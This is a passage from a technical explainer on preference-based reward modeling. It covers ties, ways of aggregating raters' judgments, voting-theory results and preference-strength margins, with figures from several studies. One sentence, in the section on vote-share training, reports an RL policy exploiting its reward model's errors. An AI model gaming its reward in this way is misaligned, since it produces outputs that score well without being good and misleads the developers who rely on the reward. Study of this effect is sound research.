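| Treatment | Gap with 40 wins for A, 20 for B, 40 ties | Gap with 2 wins for A, 1 for B, 97 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Half a win each | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the 97 raters who chose a tie meant that the two responses were equally good, a gap of 0.02 looks about right, and 0.69 is too large because it reflects the judgments of only three of the hundred raters. If they meant that they couldn't tell which was better, and the other three raters are experts, 0.69 may be closer to right and 0.02 too small.

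With β at 0.1, the three gaps for the first set of votes would multiply the ideal policy's odds of A against B by about 58 if ties count as half-wins, 135 under Rao–Kupper, and 1,024 under Davidson or if ties are dropped.

In practice, Davidson matches dropping ties less closely, because the calculation above fitted ν to this one pair, while a training run normally uses one value for the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues fixed ν at 1 for Davidson and α at ln 3 for Rao–Kupper, so that evenly matched responses tie half the time under both. With those values, the first set of votes gives a gap of 0.81 under Davidson and 0.56 under Rao–Kupper. Both are larger than before because the fixed values predict more ties than the 40 that occurred, and a wider gap between A and B lowers that prediction.

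With a shared ν, a tie also pulls the gap toward zero under either model. At these settings, the slope of the loss for a tied pair with a current gap of 1 is 0.37 for Rao–Kupper and 0.12 for Davidson, compared with 0.23 for a target of one half.

### What happens when developers train on ties

Chen and colleagues built both tie models into DPO and tested them on summarization and on translation from Chinese and French into English. They had no ties labeled by people, so they constructed some. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, they first trained an ordinary DPO model, then counted the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties,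 or 15% of the pairs.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. The ties did not harm the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions, which performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the reference model.

On new Chinese–English pairs, with β = 0.1, the model trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average gap of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. It strongly favored one of two nearly equal translations, but in no consistent direction. For the Rao–Kupper version trained on ties, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. This version recognized 72% of the ties, compared with 33% for the model trained only on clear pairs, but it recognized fewer of the clear pairs (75% instead of 87%).

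Liu, Ge and Zhu started from the claim that forced choices make preferences look weaker than they are. If raters behave as Rao and Kupper supposed and guess at random when they see no difference, an ordinary reward model learns gaps that are too small. By Liu, Ge and Zhu's formula, when e^α = 5, small gaps shrink by about 44%, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.96 in absolute terms. Lowering β could offset this if all gaps shrank by the same percentage, but large gaps shrink by a smaller percentage than small ones.

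They corrected for this in DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has no ties. With a very small model (160 million parameters), accuracy on test pairs rose from 53% to 60% at the best of three settings. With a larger model (2.8 billion parameters), the corrected version won 56% of comparisons against ordinary DPO when a Llama model judged them, and 54% when a Qwen model did. Both win rates exclude ties, meaning comparisons without a clear winner.

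The team couldn't afford human labels for its test of training on ties, so it used the same two language models to label them. Llama labeled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen labeled 3,553. Because so few ties would barely affect training, the researchers built smaller training sets with different shares of ties. The tie-aware version's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties and was largest when every pair was a tie. That case is rather artificial, because ordinary DPO was then trained only on pairs whose winner was arbitrary according to the labeling model. The low counts are also hard to reconcile with the setting e^α = 5, which implies that evenly matched responses tie two thirds of the time.

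Guo and colleagues had some human ties, from Chatbot Arena votes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on data without ties and on data in which ties made up 17% of the pairs. Adding ties lowered accuracy on pairs with a clear winner from 77.5% to 76.3% for ordinary DPO, but raised it from 76.8% to 78.5% for their Rao–Kupper version. On UltraFeedback, where equal GPT-4 scores counted as ties, adding 20% ties lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for DPO and 0.8 for the Rao–Kupper version. These differences are small and not all in the same direction.

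All three studies trained ordinary DPO on tied pairs with one response in each marked as the winner. Their results are therefore good evidence against giving ties a hard label. They don't show that a special tie model is better than a target of one half, because none of the studies tested that target.

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested training on ties, using labels from a large reward model instead of people. They trained two small reward models on 32,768 pairs each, replacing anywhere from none to all of the clear pairs with ties, which had a target of one half. With up to 75% ties, accuracy on similar data was slightly higher than with none. One model's accuracy rose from 93.6% with no ties to 95.3% when half the pairs were ties. Results on a separate benchmark were mixed. Training failed when every pair was a tie, which makes sense because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every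 response the same score.

The larger effect was on confidence. The two models trained without ties both ranked more than 92% of pairs correctly, but their reward gaps were far too large. Their losses, measured against the labeling model's probabilities, were 1.04 and 6.48, worse than the 0.69 they would get by always answering 50%. Adding 25% ties cut the losses to 0.33 and 0.60.

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue from this that explicit tie models are unnecessary, because a reward model needs to capture the direction of preferences but, unlike a football forecaster, doesn't need to predict draws. On the current evidence, a target of one half seems the sensible default because it needs no extra setting and keeps the information in ties. The case for Rao–Kupper is stronger where raters had a tie button and the developer can estimate the threshold from their answers.

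### When several answers are acceptable

When a rater prefers one of two responses, the comparison can hide that the rater finds both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to accept or reject responses one at a time. The prompts covered topics such as religion, language and work, and each came with three responses from different language models. They illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

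For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of raters. For 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most support. Chua and colleagues conclude that picking one winner per prompt discards responses with majority support, and that forcing raters to choose can artificially create the agreement assumed in training.

The 79% mostly reflects how often participants accepted responses, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Only three people judged each prompt, so two acceptances made a majority, and participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. A more direct result is that participants accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 cases, which a forced choice could not have recorded. But they never compared the responses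 they accepted, so we don't know how many of these cases would have been ties. The team also didn't train a model, so we don't know whether the information lost in a forced choice would change one.

### Leaving the policy free or teaching it that both will do

What a tie meant is a question of fact that a better interface or a follow-up question can often settle. Even if the raters find A and B equally good, the developer still has to decide what the policy should learn from that.

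Dropping the tied pair leaves the policy with no target for it. The policy will still favor A or B to some degree, depending on what it learned from other pairs. If longer responses usually won in those pairs, the longer of the two will probably become more likely. The translation results above suggest that such preferences can be strong.

A target of one half, or an explicit tie, trains the policy to treat both responses as having equal reward. Chen and colleagues point out that the ideal policy still keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model writes A nine times as often as B, the trained model will too. A developer who wants both answers to appear regularly has to pursue that separately.

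A gap of zero doesn't teach the policy that both answers are acceptable either, because two terrible responses can have the same gap. To teach acceptability, the data need comparisons with other responses or separate judgments of acceptability. The tie cases in *RewardBench 2* (2025) test whether a reward model scores every valid answer above every wrong one, and whether the valid answers' scores differ less from each other than from those of the wrong answers.

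When two phrasings of an email are equally good, it hardly matters how a developer handles the tie, and dropping it loses little. It matters more for the Malaysian date. If the model stops giving 1963 because of a stylistic habit it learned from unrelated pairs, training has in effect favored one answer where the raters declined to. In Coyne's terms, raters with authority who call a tie have made a decision, and discarding the tie overrules them. A developer who thinks both answers should remain available therefore has a reason to keep the tie in training, even if that slightly reduces accuracy elsewhere.

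## Combining several raters into one target

After deciding how to treat ties, a developer still has to combine the five scores of +1, +1, +1, 0 and −3 into a training target. The usual rules for doing this differ in which raters' views they count and how much weight they give each one.

| Rule | Result for the five-rater example | Whose view counts, and for how much |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins, so the target is 1 | The larger side decides, and the smaller side counts for nothing |
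| Median score | +1, a slight win for A | The middle rater decides, however extreme the others are |
| Mean score | 0, a tie | Raters count in proportion to how strong their scores are |
| Vote share as a soft label | 0.70 | Every rater of the pair counts equally, however strong the preference |
| Pooling, with every judgment as its own training example | Five examples that average 0.70 | Every judgment counts equally, so people who rate more pairs count for more |
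| Reliability weighting | Depends on the raters' records | Raters who usually agree with the consensus count for more |
| Separate models for raters or groups | No single target | Nobody is outvoted in training, but the developer must decide later whose model to use |

Both figures of 0.70 count the 0 as half a win for each response.

If an odd number of raters all take a side, the median always falls on the majority's side, so these two rules differ mainly when there are ties. The mean is more sensitive to the size of each score. One −3 cancels three +1s, but if the fifth rater had given −2, the mean would have been +0.2 and A would have won. A rater can therefore change the mean by exaggerating, but not the median in this example, which is +1 whether the fifth score is −1 or −3.

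Using the vote share as a soft label is equivalent to pooling for a single pair, but not across a dataset. If one pair has ten raters and another has two, pooling gives the first pair five times the weight of the second, while using one soft label per pair weights them equally.

### Majority labels depend on the size of the panel

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the same is true of many similar pairs. For each pair the developer draws a new panel at random. If the developer pools the judgments, about 60% of them favor A, whether each panel has one member or a hundred. With majority labels and three raters, A wins whenever two or three of them prefer it:

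0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

| Raters per pair | Share of pooled judgments favoring A | Share of majority labels favoring A | Best reward gap for majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.71 |

As panels grow, the share of majority labels favoring A approaches 1. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by about 58 when trained on pooled judgments, 450 when trained on majority labels from three raters, and 2,100 when trained on majority labels from five. So a developer who hires more raters to represent the public better, but then takes majority votes, represents the 40% who prefer B worse.

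The same arithmetic can make a panel more accurate than its members if the question has a right answer. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority vote of a panel of five is right 68% of the time, and that of a large panel is almost always right. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785.

### When the rules pick different winners

So far the rules have differed in the size of the lead they give A, but with three responses they can also differ in which response they rank first. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. Majority labels for the three pairs put A first, B second and C last.

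A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the judgments, with the same number of comparisons for each pair, scores B 0.31 above A and A 1.24 above C. It therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A.

This follows from the slope of the loss, which for one pair is the predicted chance of a win minus the actual share of wins. At the best fit, these differences sum to zero for each response, so its predicted wins over all its comparisons equal its actual wins. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so the order of the scores has to match the order of total wins. B wins 70% of its comparisons (40% against A and 100% against C), A wins 60%, and C wins 20%, so B scores highest. Ranking responses by total wins is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

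One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. But the result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. B leads A because it beats C, which everyone ranks below B. Without the comparisons between B and C, the same training puts A ahead of both by 0.41. Majority labels have a different weakness. With three or more groups of voters, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce all three labels.

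*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the general result that a reward model trained with Bradley–Terry on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and a model that can assign any score to any response. The result applies to any "hidden context", the paper's term for anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed.

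They illustrate this with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit to 80% of users by 1 unit and raises it for the other 20% by 20 units. The average benefit rises by 3.2 units, but users would vote against including it 80 to 20.

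More comparisons of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, because populations with very different strengths of feeling can produce identical votes. The two rankings do agree when people's differences from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every response. It is also not obvious that strong feelings should carry more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

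They tested hidden context on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and the rest for harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers from a model. The reward model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of pairs, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The one trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. Next they trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, and ranked the responses by a score near the bottom of that range. The better of two versions cut the figure from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The developer knew which standard applied to each pair in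 this data and could have recorded it, but nobody has that record when raters interpret one instruction in different ways.

A Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-response example, the 60% who want A could claim to prefer C to B. That would cut B's share of wins from 70% to 40%, and A would come first. A paid rater who sees isolated pairs has little motive or opportunity to do this, but an organized group that knows its ratings will shape a public model has both.

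### How much average satisfaction can a rule lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly comparisons can mislead a developer who wants to satisfy users on average. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the user chooses between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model based on those utilities. A number, here called k, sets how reliably choices follow utilities. At k = 5, a user choosing between responses with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

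The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 1.08 at k = 1 and 2.53 at k = 5. In the second case the best possible method may deliver only about 40% of the achievable average. It may seem odd that more reliable raters make things worse. The reason is that people who almost always choose their favorite do so whether they care a little or a lot, so their choices say nothing about strength.

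For standard RLHF and DPO, the worst case is at least about k when k is large, which is twice the minimum. If the policy may drift only so far from its reference model, the worst case can grow exponentially with k, and if the developer also samples the two responses of a pair in a correlated way, it can be arbitrarily large for a given k. Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores and looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. It achieves the minimum with or without the limit on drift.

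This worst-case guarantee is an argument for Nash learning, but it doesn't show that Nash learning gives the better response in every case. In the three-response example, Nash learning always gives A because A beats each of the other two. If the 60% like B almost as much as A, and the 40% find A useless, people would be happier on average with B, which standard training ranks first.

### When everyone agrees and the model does not

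Average satisfaction is one standard for judging a rule. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, used two others from voting theory:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it does.

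The three-response example already violates the second requirement. Bradley–Terry training satisfies the first when each response can take any score and every pair is compared equally often. But Ge and colleagues proved that when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of a response's features, both requirements can fail for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses.

In the construction by Ge and colleagues, every response has two features, x and y. A larger group of voters judges responses by x + y and a smaller group by −x. The two groups rank three responses, at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), in opposite orders. Since voters split in the same proportion on every pair, the best fit spaces the three scores evenly, which a weighted sum of x and y can do only if y has no weight. Ge and colleagues then add a near copy of each response. If the copy of the third response is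 at (−0.01, 0.02), both groups prefer it to the original by 0.01, but a reward that depends only on x scores it lower. Training on comparisons between near copies hardly helps, because those comparisons barely affect the loss.

Taking majorities first does not solve the problem, since Ge and colleagues also proved that every linear rule that uses only majority preferences violates Pareto optimality in some case. They designed a rule that meets both requirements, but it chooses among rankings instead of minimizing a loss, so it is awkward to fit into ordinary training.

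Real reward models are much more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that some extra flexibility is not enough, since a polynomial reward of any fixed degree or a small neural network can still reverse unanimous preferences. They attribute this to disagreement, which penalizes large reward gaps in either direction, so the model limits them to the comparisons that are most common or between the most different responses. For linear rewards, they recovered Pareto optimality in an idealized setting where the responses in every pair differ by the same amount and the differences are spread evenly over all directions, though majority consistency can still fail there. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the training algorithm, and reports fewer violations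 of both requirements than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real data.

These proofs show that failures exist, but not that they are common. Hundreds of raters rarely all agree, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to a handful of written principles, treating each as a voter. A violation would then mean that a response both less helpful and more toxic than another gets the higher reward.

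### Weighting raters

Ge and colleagues note that fitting a model by maximum likelihood belongs to a tradition in which raters give noisy estimates of one common truth. The method of the statisticians Dawid and Skene, from 1979, states that assumption openly. It supposes that each item has one correct answer and that each rater has personal error rates, and it estimates both together:

1. Take the majority answer for each item as a provisional truth.
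2. Estimate each rater's error rates against it.
3. Recompute the probability of each answer, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

In a simple version with two answers, a rater who is right with probability a adds ln(a / (1 − a)) to the log-odds of the answer they chose. Without the tie, the five-rater example has three votes for A and one for B. If all four raters are right 70% of the time, each vote has a weight of 0.85 and the probability that A is better is 0.84. If the dissenter is instead right 95% of the time, that vote has a weight of 2.94, more than the other three combined, and the probability for A falls to 0.40. A developer should want this result for a dosage question when the dissenter is the only pharmacist on the panel.

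The method can give zero weight to a minority with consistent tastes. Suppose 60% of raters like detailed answers and 40% like short ones, length decides their preference on half of the pairs, and everyone agrees about the rest. Once the method treats the majority's taste as the truth, the minority appears to be wrong on half of its judgments. Its estimated accuracy is 0.5, so its weight is ln(0.5 / 0.5), or zero. These raters' votes then have no effect on any pair, including those where they agree with everyone else. If length decided more than half of the pairs, their weight would be negative, and a vote for B would count as evidence for A. The resulting target is the probability that A is truly better, not the share of raters who prefer it, so with enough raters it moves toward 0 or 1 even when opinion is split.

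Pooling has no explicit weights, but it gives more influence to raters who label more items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, some annotators labeled 3 items and others as many as 4,800. Pooled training therefore gives the busiest annotator 1,600 times the influence of the least busy. Majority votes and vote shares don't remove the imbalance, because prolific raters vote on more items. A developer can divide the weight of each judgment by the number of judgments its rater made, so that every rater counts equally, but then a careless rater with three labels has as much influence as a careful one with thousands. Capping each rater's total weight is a compromise between pooling and equal weighting.

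### Separate models for raters or groups

A developer can train a model to predict each rater's answers instead of combining them, usually with a separate output for each rater on top of a shared network. This requires knowing which rater gave each label and having enough labels from each rater. Belay and colleagues reduced this requirement by grouping raters who tend to agree, typically into three clusters, and predicting each cluster's answer. Across 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, they report better results than with either majority labels or a model of every rater. However, they scored the results against majority labels, so the gain is in predicting the majority and provides little evidence about whether the clusters preserved minority views.

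Someone also has to decide which model's output to use. Averaging all the outputs brings back the aggregation that the separate models were meant to avoid. Giving each user the output for their own group avoids it, but only works if the user's group is known. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally large groups that each value a different one of two responses. Any policy that treats both groups the same satisfies people half of the time on average, while a policy that takes the user's group as input can satisfy everyone.

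They also devised a method for overlapping groups, where one user may belong to several. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy for everyone. Coffee is an easy case because nobody minds if a stranger gets a different one. Whether a model helps with a dangerous request affects many people besides the user, so serving each group its own preference is contestable.

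### What training on vote shares changes

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared majority labels with vote shares as soft labels by training Bradley–Terry reward models on four datasets. This table gives the results on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Cross-entropy is the average loss, so lower is better. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.69.

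| Training data and model size | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.58 | 0.90 |
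| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Neither kind of label reliably produces more accurate models. Across two benchmarks, soft labels gave higher accuracy in 6 of the 12 comparisons and majority labels in 5. Soft labels gave lower cross-entropy in 9 of the 12, and the largest differences all favored them. Models trained on majority labels often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

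Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small language model, and had a larger reward model grade its responses. When the reward models only had to pick the best of up to 64 responses, both kinds of label worked about equally well. Under reinforcement learning, the policy whose reward model was trained on majority labels learned to exploit that model's errors, and its grades soon fell. This fits the arithmetic of panel size, since majority labels widen the gaps between rewards. Reinforcement learning is affected by the size of those gaps, while picking the best response depends only on the order of the rewards.

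The study is a weaker test of human disagreement than it appears, because the "raters" in PersonalLLM are ten reward models and the grader was also a reward model. The researchers also dropped every evenly split pair, where the two kinds of label differ most. The 44.7% in the first row is below chance, so something went wrong in that run.

Three other studies from 2026 found a similar pattern in classifiers, which sort texts into categories and do not train a language model's behavior. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used five raters' judgments of the severity of about 9,500 cyberbullying comments. Training on the share of raters who chose each label, instead of on the majority label, raised F1, an accuracy score that gives rare categories equal weight, only from 0.685 to 0.696. But the error in predicting how the raters would split, measured by the Brier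 score, fell by almost half, from 0.294 to 0.155.

Most of that second gain did not require retraining. Dividing the majority-trained model's outputs by a single constant, which makes it less confident everywhere, cut the error to 0.182. A slightly more complex correction, fitted to the raters' shares, cut it to 0.144. On an irony dataset that recorded raters' gender, a model trained to predict shares matched both men's and women's judgments better. The gap between the two groups stayed the same, because a shared model makes one prediction per comment.

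Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, compared majority labels, soft labels and a separate output for each rater as ways to train classifiers to detect sexism in Arabic comments. The three approaches had average F1 scores between 0.751 and 0.755. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' judgments on disputed comments but moved them further from those judgments on unanimous ones. None of the models reliably predicted which comments people would dispute.

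In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) compared three approaches to classifying hate speech: majority labels, soft labels and separate outputs for each rater. Overall accuracy was about 69% with all three. When raters had split between "hateful" and "offensive" and the model chose wrongly, its average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with per-rater outputs. But on disputed posts that the majority called offensive, the per-rater model's accuracy was 25%, compared with 45% for the model trained on majority labels. Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the per-rater outputs to get one answer, and acknowledge that this may have obscured the minority's views.

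It makes sense that accuracy barely moves, because a vote share of 0.6 and a majority label of 1 favor the same answer and differ only in how strongly. That difference hardly matters for a classifier that reports one category, but it matters more for a reward model, because the ideal policy depends on the size of the gap between rewards. The simple correction also has an equivalent in RLHF, where dividing every reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. This would help with a reward model that is overconfident about everything, but it shrinks the gaps for agreed and disputed pairs by the same proportion.

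### The case for majority voting

Majority voting removes most careless errors. Suppose all five raters prefer A, but each independently clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. Pooling their judgments gives A a share of 0.90, as though a tenth of people preferred B, while the majority vote is wrong in only 0.9% of pairs. Belay and colleagues, who criticize majority voting elsewhere, consider it adequate for objective tasks such as labeling parts of speech.

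Majority voting also takes little work once the judgments are collected. It needs no rater identities or estimates of reliability, and every training program accepts its output. It yields one definite standard, which a developer can publish and test a model against. A company that wants its model to follow a house policy on medical advice has little use for a target of 0.7. In Coyne's terms, when raters extend the designers' judgment, a majority vote is a sensible way to find out what the designers' rules imply.

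Developers can check whether slips plausibly explain their raters' disagreement. If five raters share one view and each slips 10% of the time, they would be unanimous on 59% of pairs and split three to two on about 8%. In the cyberbullying data, where raters chose among several levels of severity, all five agreed on 4.1% of comments and split three to two on 29%. No plausible rate of slips would produce those figures, so a majority vote on such data mostly overrules raters who meant the ratings they gave.

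## Turning strength of preference into numbers

In the five-rater example, a majority vote counts the −3 as one vote against three, even though the fifth rater called B much better and the three who preferred A called it only slightly better. A developer who collects such grades has to decide whether the strength of a preference should affect the training target, and by how much.

The grades are informative. In the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues found that 93% of the strongest preferences came with a difference of three or four points between the two responses' separate helpfulness scores, while slight preferences most often came with a difference of one. Strong preferences are also easier to predict. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a reward model that picked the preferred response in 80.7% of pairs where raters had called it "significantly better". Its accuracy on pairs in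 the weakest grade was 54.7%, not much better than guessing.

### Four ways to put strength into the loss

Let m be the strength of a preference, with 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. As before, d is the reward of A minus the reward of B.

The Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the gap. For a rater who prefers A, the loss becomes

loss = −ln σ(d − m)

With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 between A's score and B's gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a gap of 0 in the ordinary formula. The loss gets small only when A's score exceeds B's by well over 3.

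Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm, as a weight:

loss = −m ln σ(d)

Giving a pair a weight of m is equivalent to repeating it m times in the data. When raters disagree about whether A or B is better, the loss is lowest when the gap between A's score and B's is ln(total weight for A / total weight for B).

A third option gives each grade its own soft label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Apple's 2024 report on its language models. The paper's example labels for four grades, from significantly to negligibly better, are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

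Afsharrad and colleagues themselves propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It extends the Rao–Kupper model of ties from one threshold to several. With thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃,

P(tie) = σ(t₁ − d) − σ(−t₁ − d)

P(A slightly better) = σ(t₂ − d) − σ(t₁ − d)

P(A better) = σ(t₃ − d) − σ(t₂ − d)

P(A much better) = 1 − σ(t₃ − d)

For preferences in the other direction, −d replaces d. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the rater chose. Training adjusts the thresholds and the rewards together, so the developer doesn't have to decide how far apart "slightly better" and "much better" should be.

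These treatments give very different results for the scores +1, +1, +1, 0 and −3:

| Treatment | Settings | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore strength, drop the tie | None | 1.10 |
| Margin, drop the tie | 1, 2, 3 | 1.71 |
| Weight | 1, 2, 3, and 0 for the tie | 0 |
| Soft label per grade | 0.75 for slightly, 0.95 for much better, 0.5 for the tie | 0.24 |
| Thresholds | If training puts them at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.23 |
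| Thresholds | If training puts them at 1, 2, 3 | 0.60 |

When β is 0.1, the ideal policy would leave the odds of A against B unchanged under weights, but multiply them by about 11 under soft labels and by about 26 million under margins.

The weighted result is 0 for the same reason that the mean score is. When the weights equal the scores, this loss always favors the same response as the mean. With soft labels, the −3 becomes a target of 0.05, because it favors B at 0.95. The five targets average 0.56, which gives a gap of 0.24.

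### Why a margin can favor the weaker preferences

It may seem odd that margins move the result further toward A when the strongest judgment favored B. The reason is that a single judgment can pull on the gap only so hard. Its pull is the slope of its loss, which never exceeds 1. A rater who slightly prefers A pulls the gap up by σ(1 − d), and the objector pulls it down by σ(d + 3). The best gap is where the two sides balance:

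3σ(1 − d) = σ(d + 3)

Without margins, the sides balance at a gap of 1.10, where each of the three raters with a slight preference pulls with a strength of 0.25 and the objector pulls with 0.75. Adding the margins at that gap raises the objector's pull to 0.98, almost the maximum. But it also raises each of the other three pulls to 0.48, for a total of 1.43, because the gap barely exceeds the slight-preference margin of 1. The gap therefore grows until the sides balance again at 1.71.

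Making the objection stronger would barely change the result. Even if the objector's margin were infinite, the gap would still be 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. Under this loss, one objector can never outvote two or more raters on the other side, however large the objector's margin. When the sides are equal in number, strength of preference decides the winner. For example, one slight preference for A and one strong preference for B give a gap of −1, which favors B.

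If the tie counts as half a win for each response, the margin result falls to 1.30, still higher than the 0.85 that comes from ignoring strength of preference.

The treatments also differ in how a slight preference affects the gap. Under margins and weights, a judgment of "slightly better" keeps widening the gap without limit, as any hard label does. A soft label of 0.75 pulls the gap toward 1.10 and narrows it if it is larger. With thresholds at 1 and 2, a slight preference pulls the gap toward 1.5, the middle of its band. If five raters all say that A is slightly better, a modest gap seems closer to what they said. The top grade in the threshold model has no upper limit, so unanimous strong preferences still widen the gap indefinitely.

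### How Meta adopted the margin and dropped it

Raters for Llama 2 graded each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta tried assigning these grades small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0), and compared both with the ordinary loss on held-out helpfulness data. The table shows how often each reward model picked the response that raters preferred.

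| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain was about half a point. Most of it came from the clearest pairs, which Meta considered the most important for improving the model.

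As a side effect, margins pushed the rewards toward two extremes, and larger margins did so more. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. An example helps to explain the effect. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, the rest prefer B, and all of them choose the top grade. The ordinary loss gives a gap of 1.39, which correctly predicts an 80% chance of preferring A. Adding a margin of 3 to every judgment gives a gap of 4.10, which would normally mean a 98% chance, so the size of the gap no longer reflects how many raters agree.

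A year later, Meta removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Another possible reason is that, as Llama 2's responses improved during the project, a growing share of pairs fell into the weakest grade, where the margin was 0 and had no effect.

Meta still used strength in Llama 3 by discarding the weaker grades, which amounts to giving "significantly better" and "better" a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. In the five-rater example, that rule would discard the three slight preferences and the tie, so B would win outright on the remaining −3. Wang and colleagues' rule of averaging the three most similar ratings would instead keep the three +1s and discard the −3, so A would win slightly.

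Other researchers have had little success with margins. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) reports no consistent improvement from either a margin or label smoothing in tests that included models of 2 and 7 billion parameters.

### What direct comparisons found

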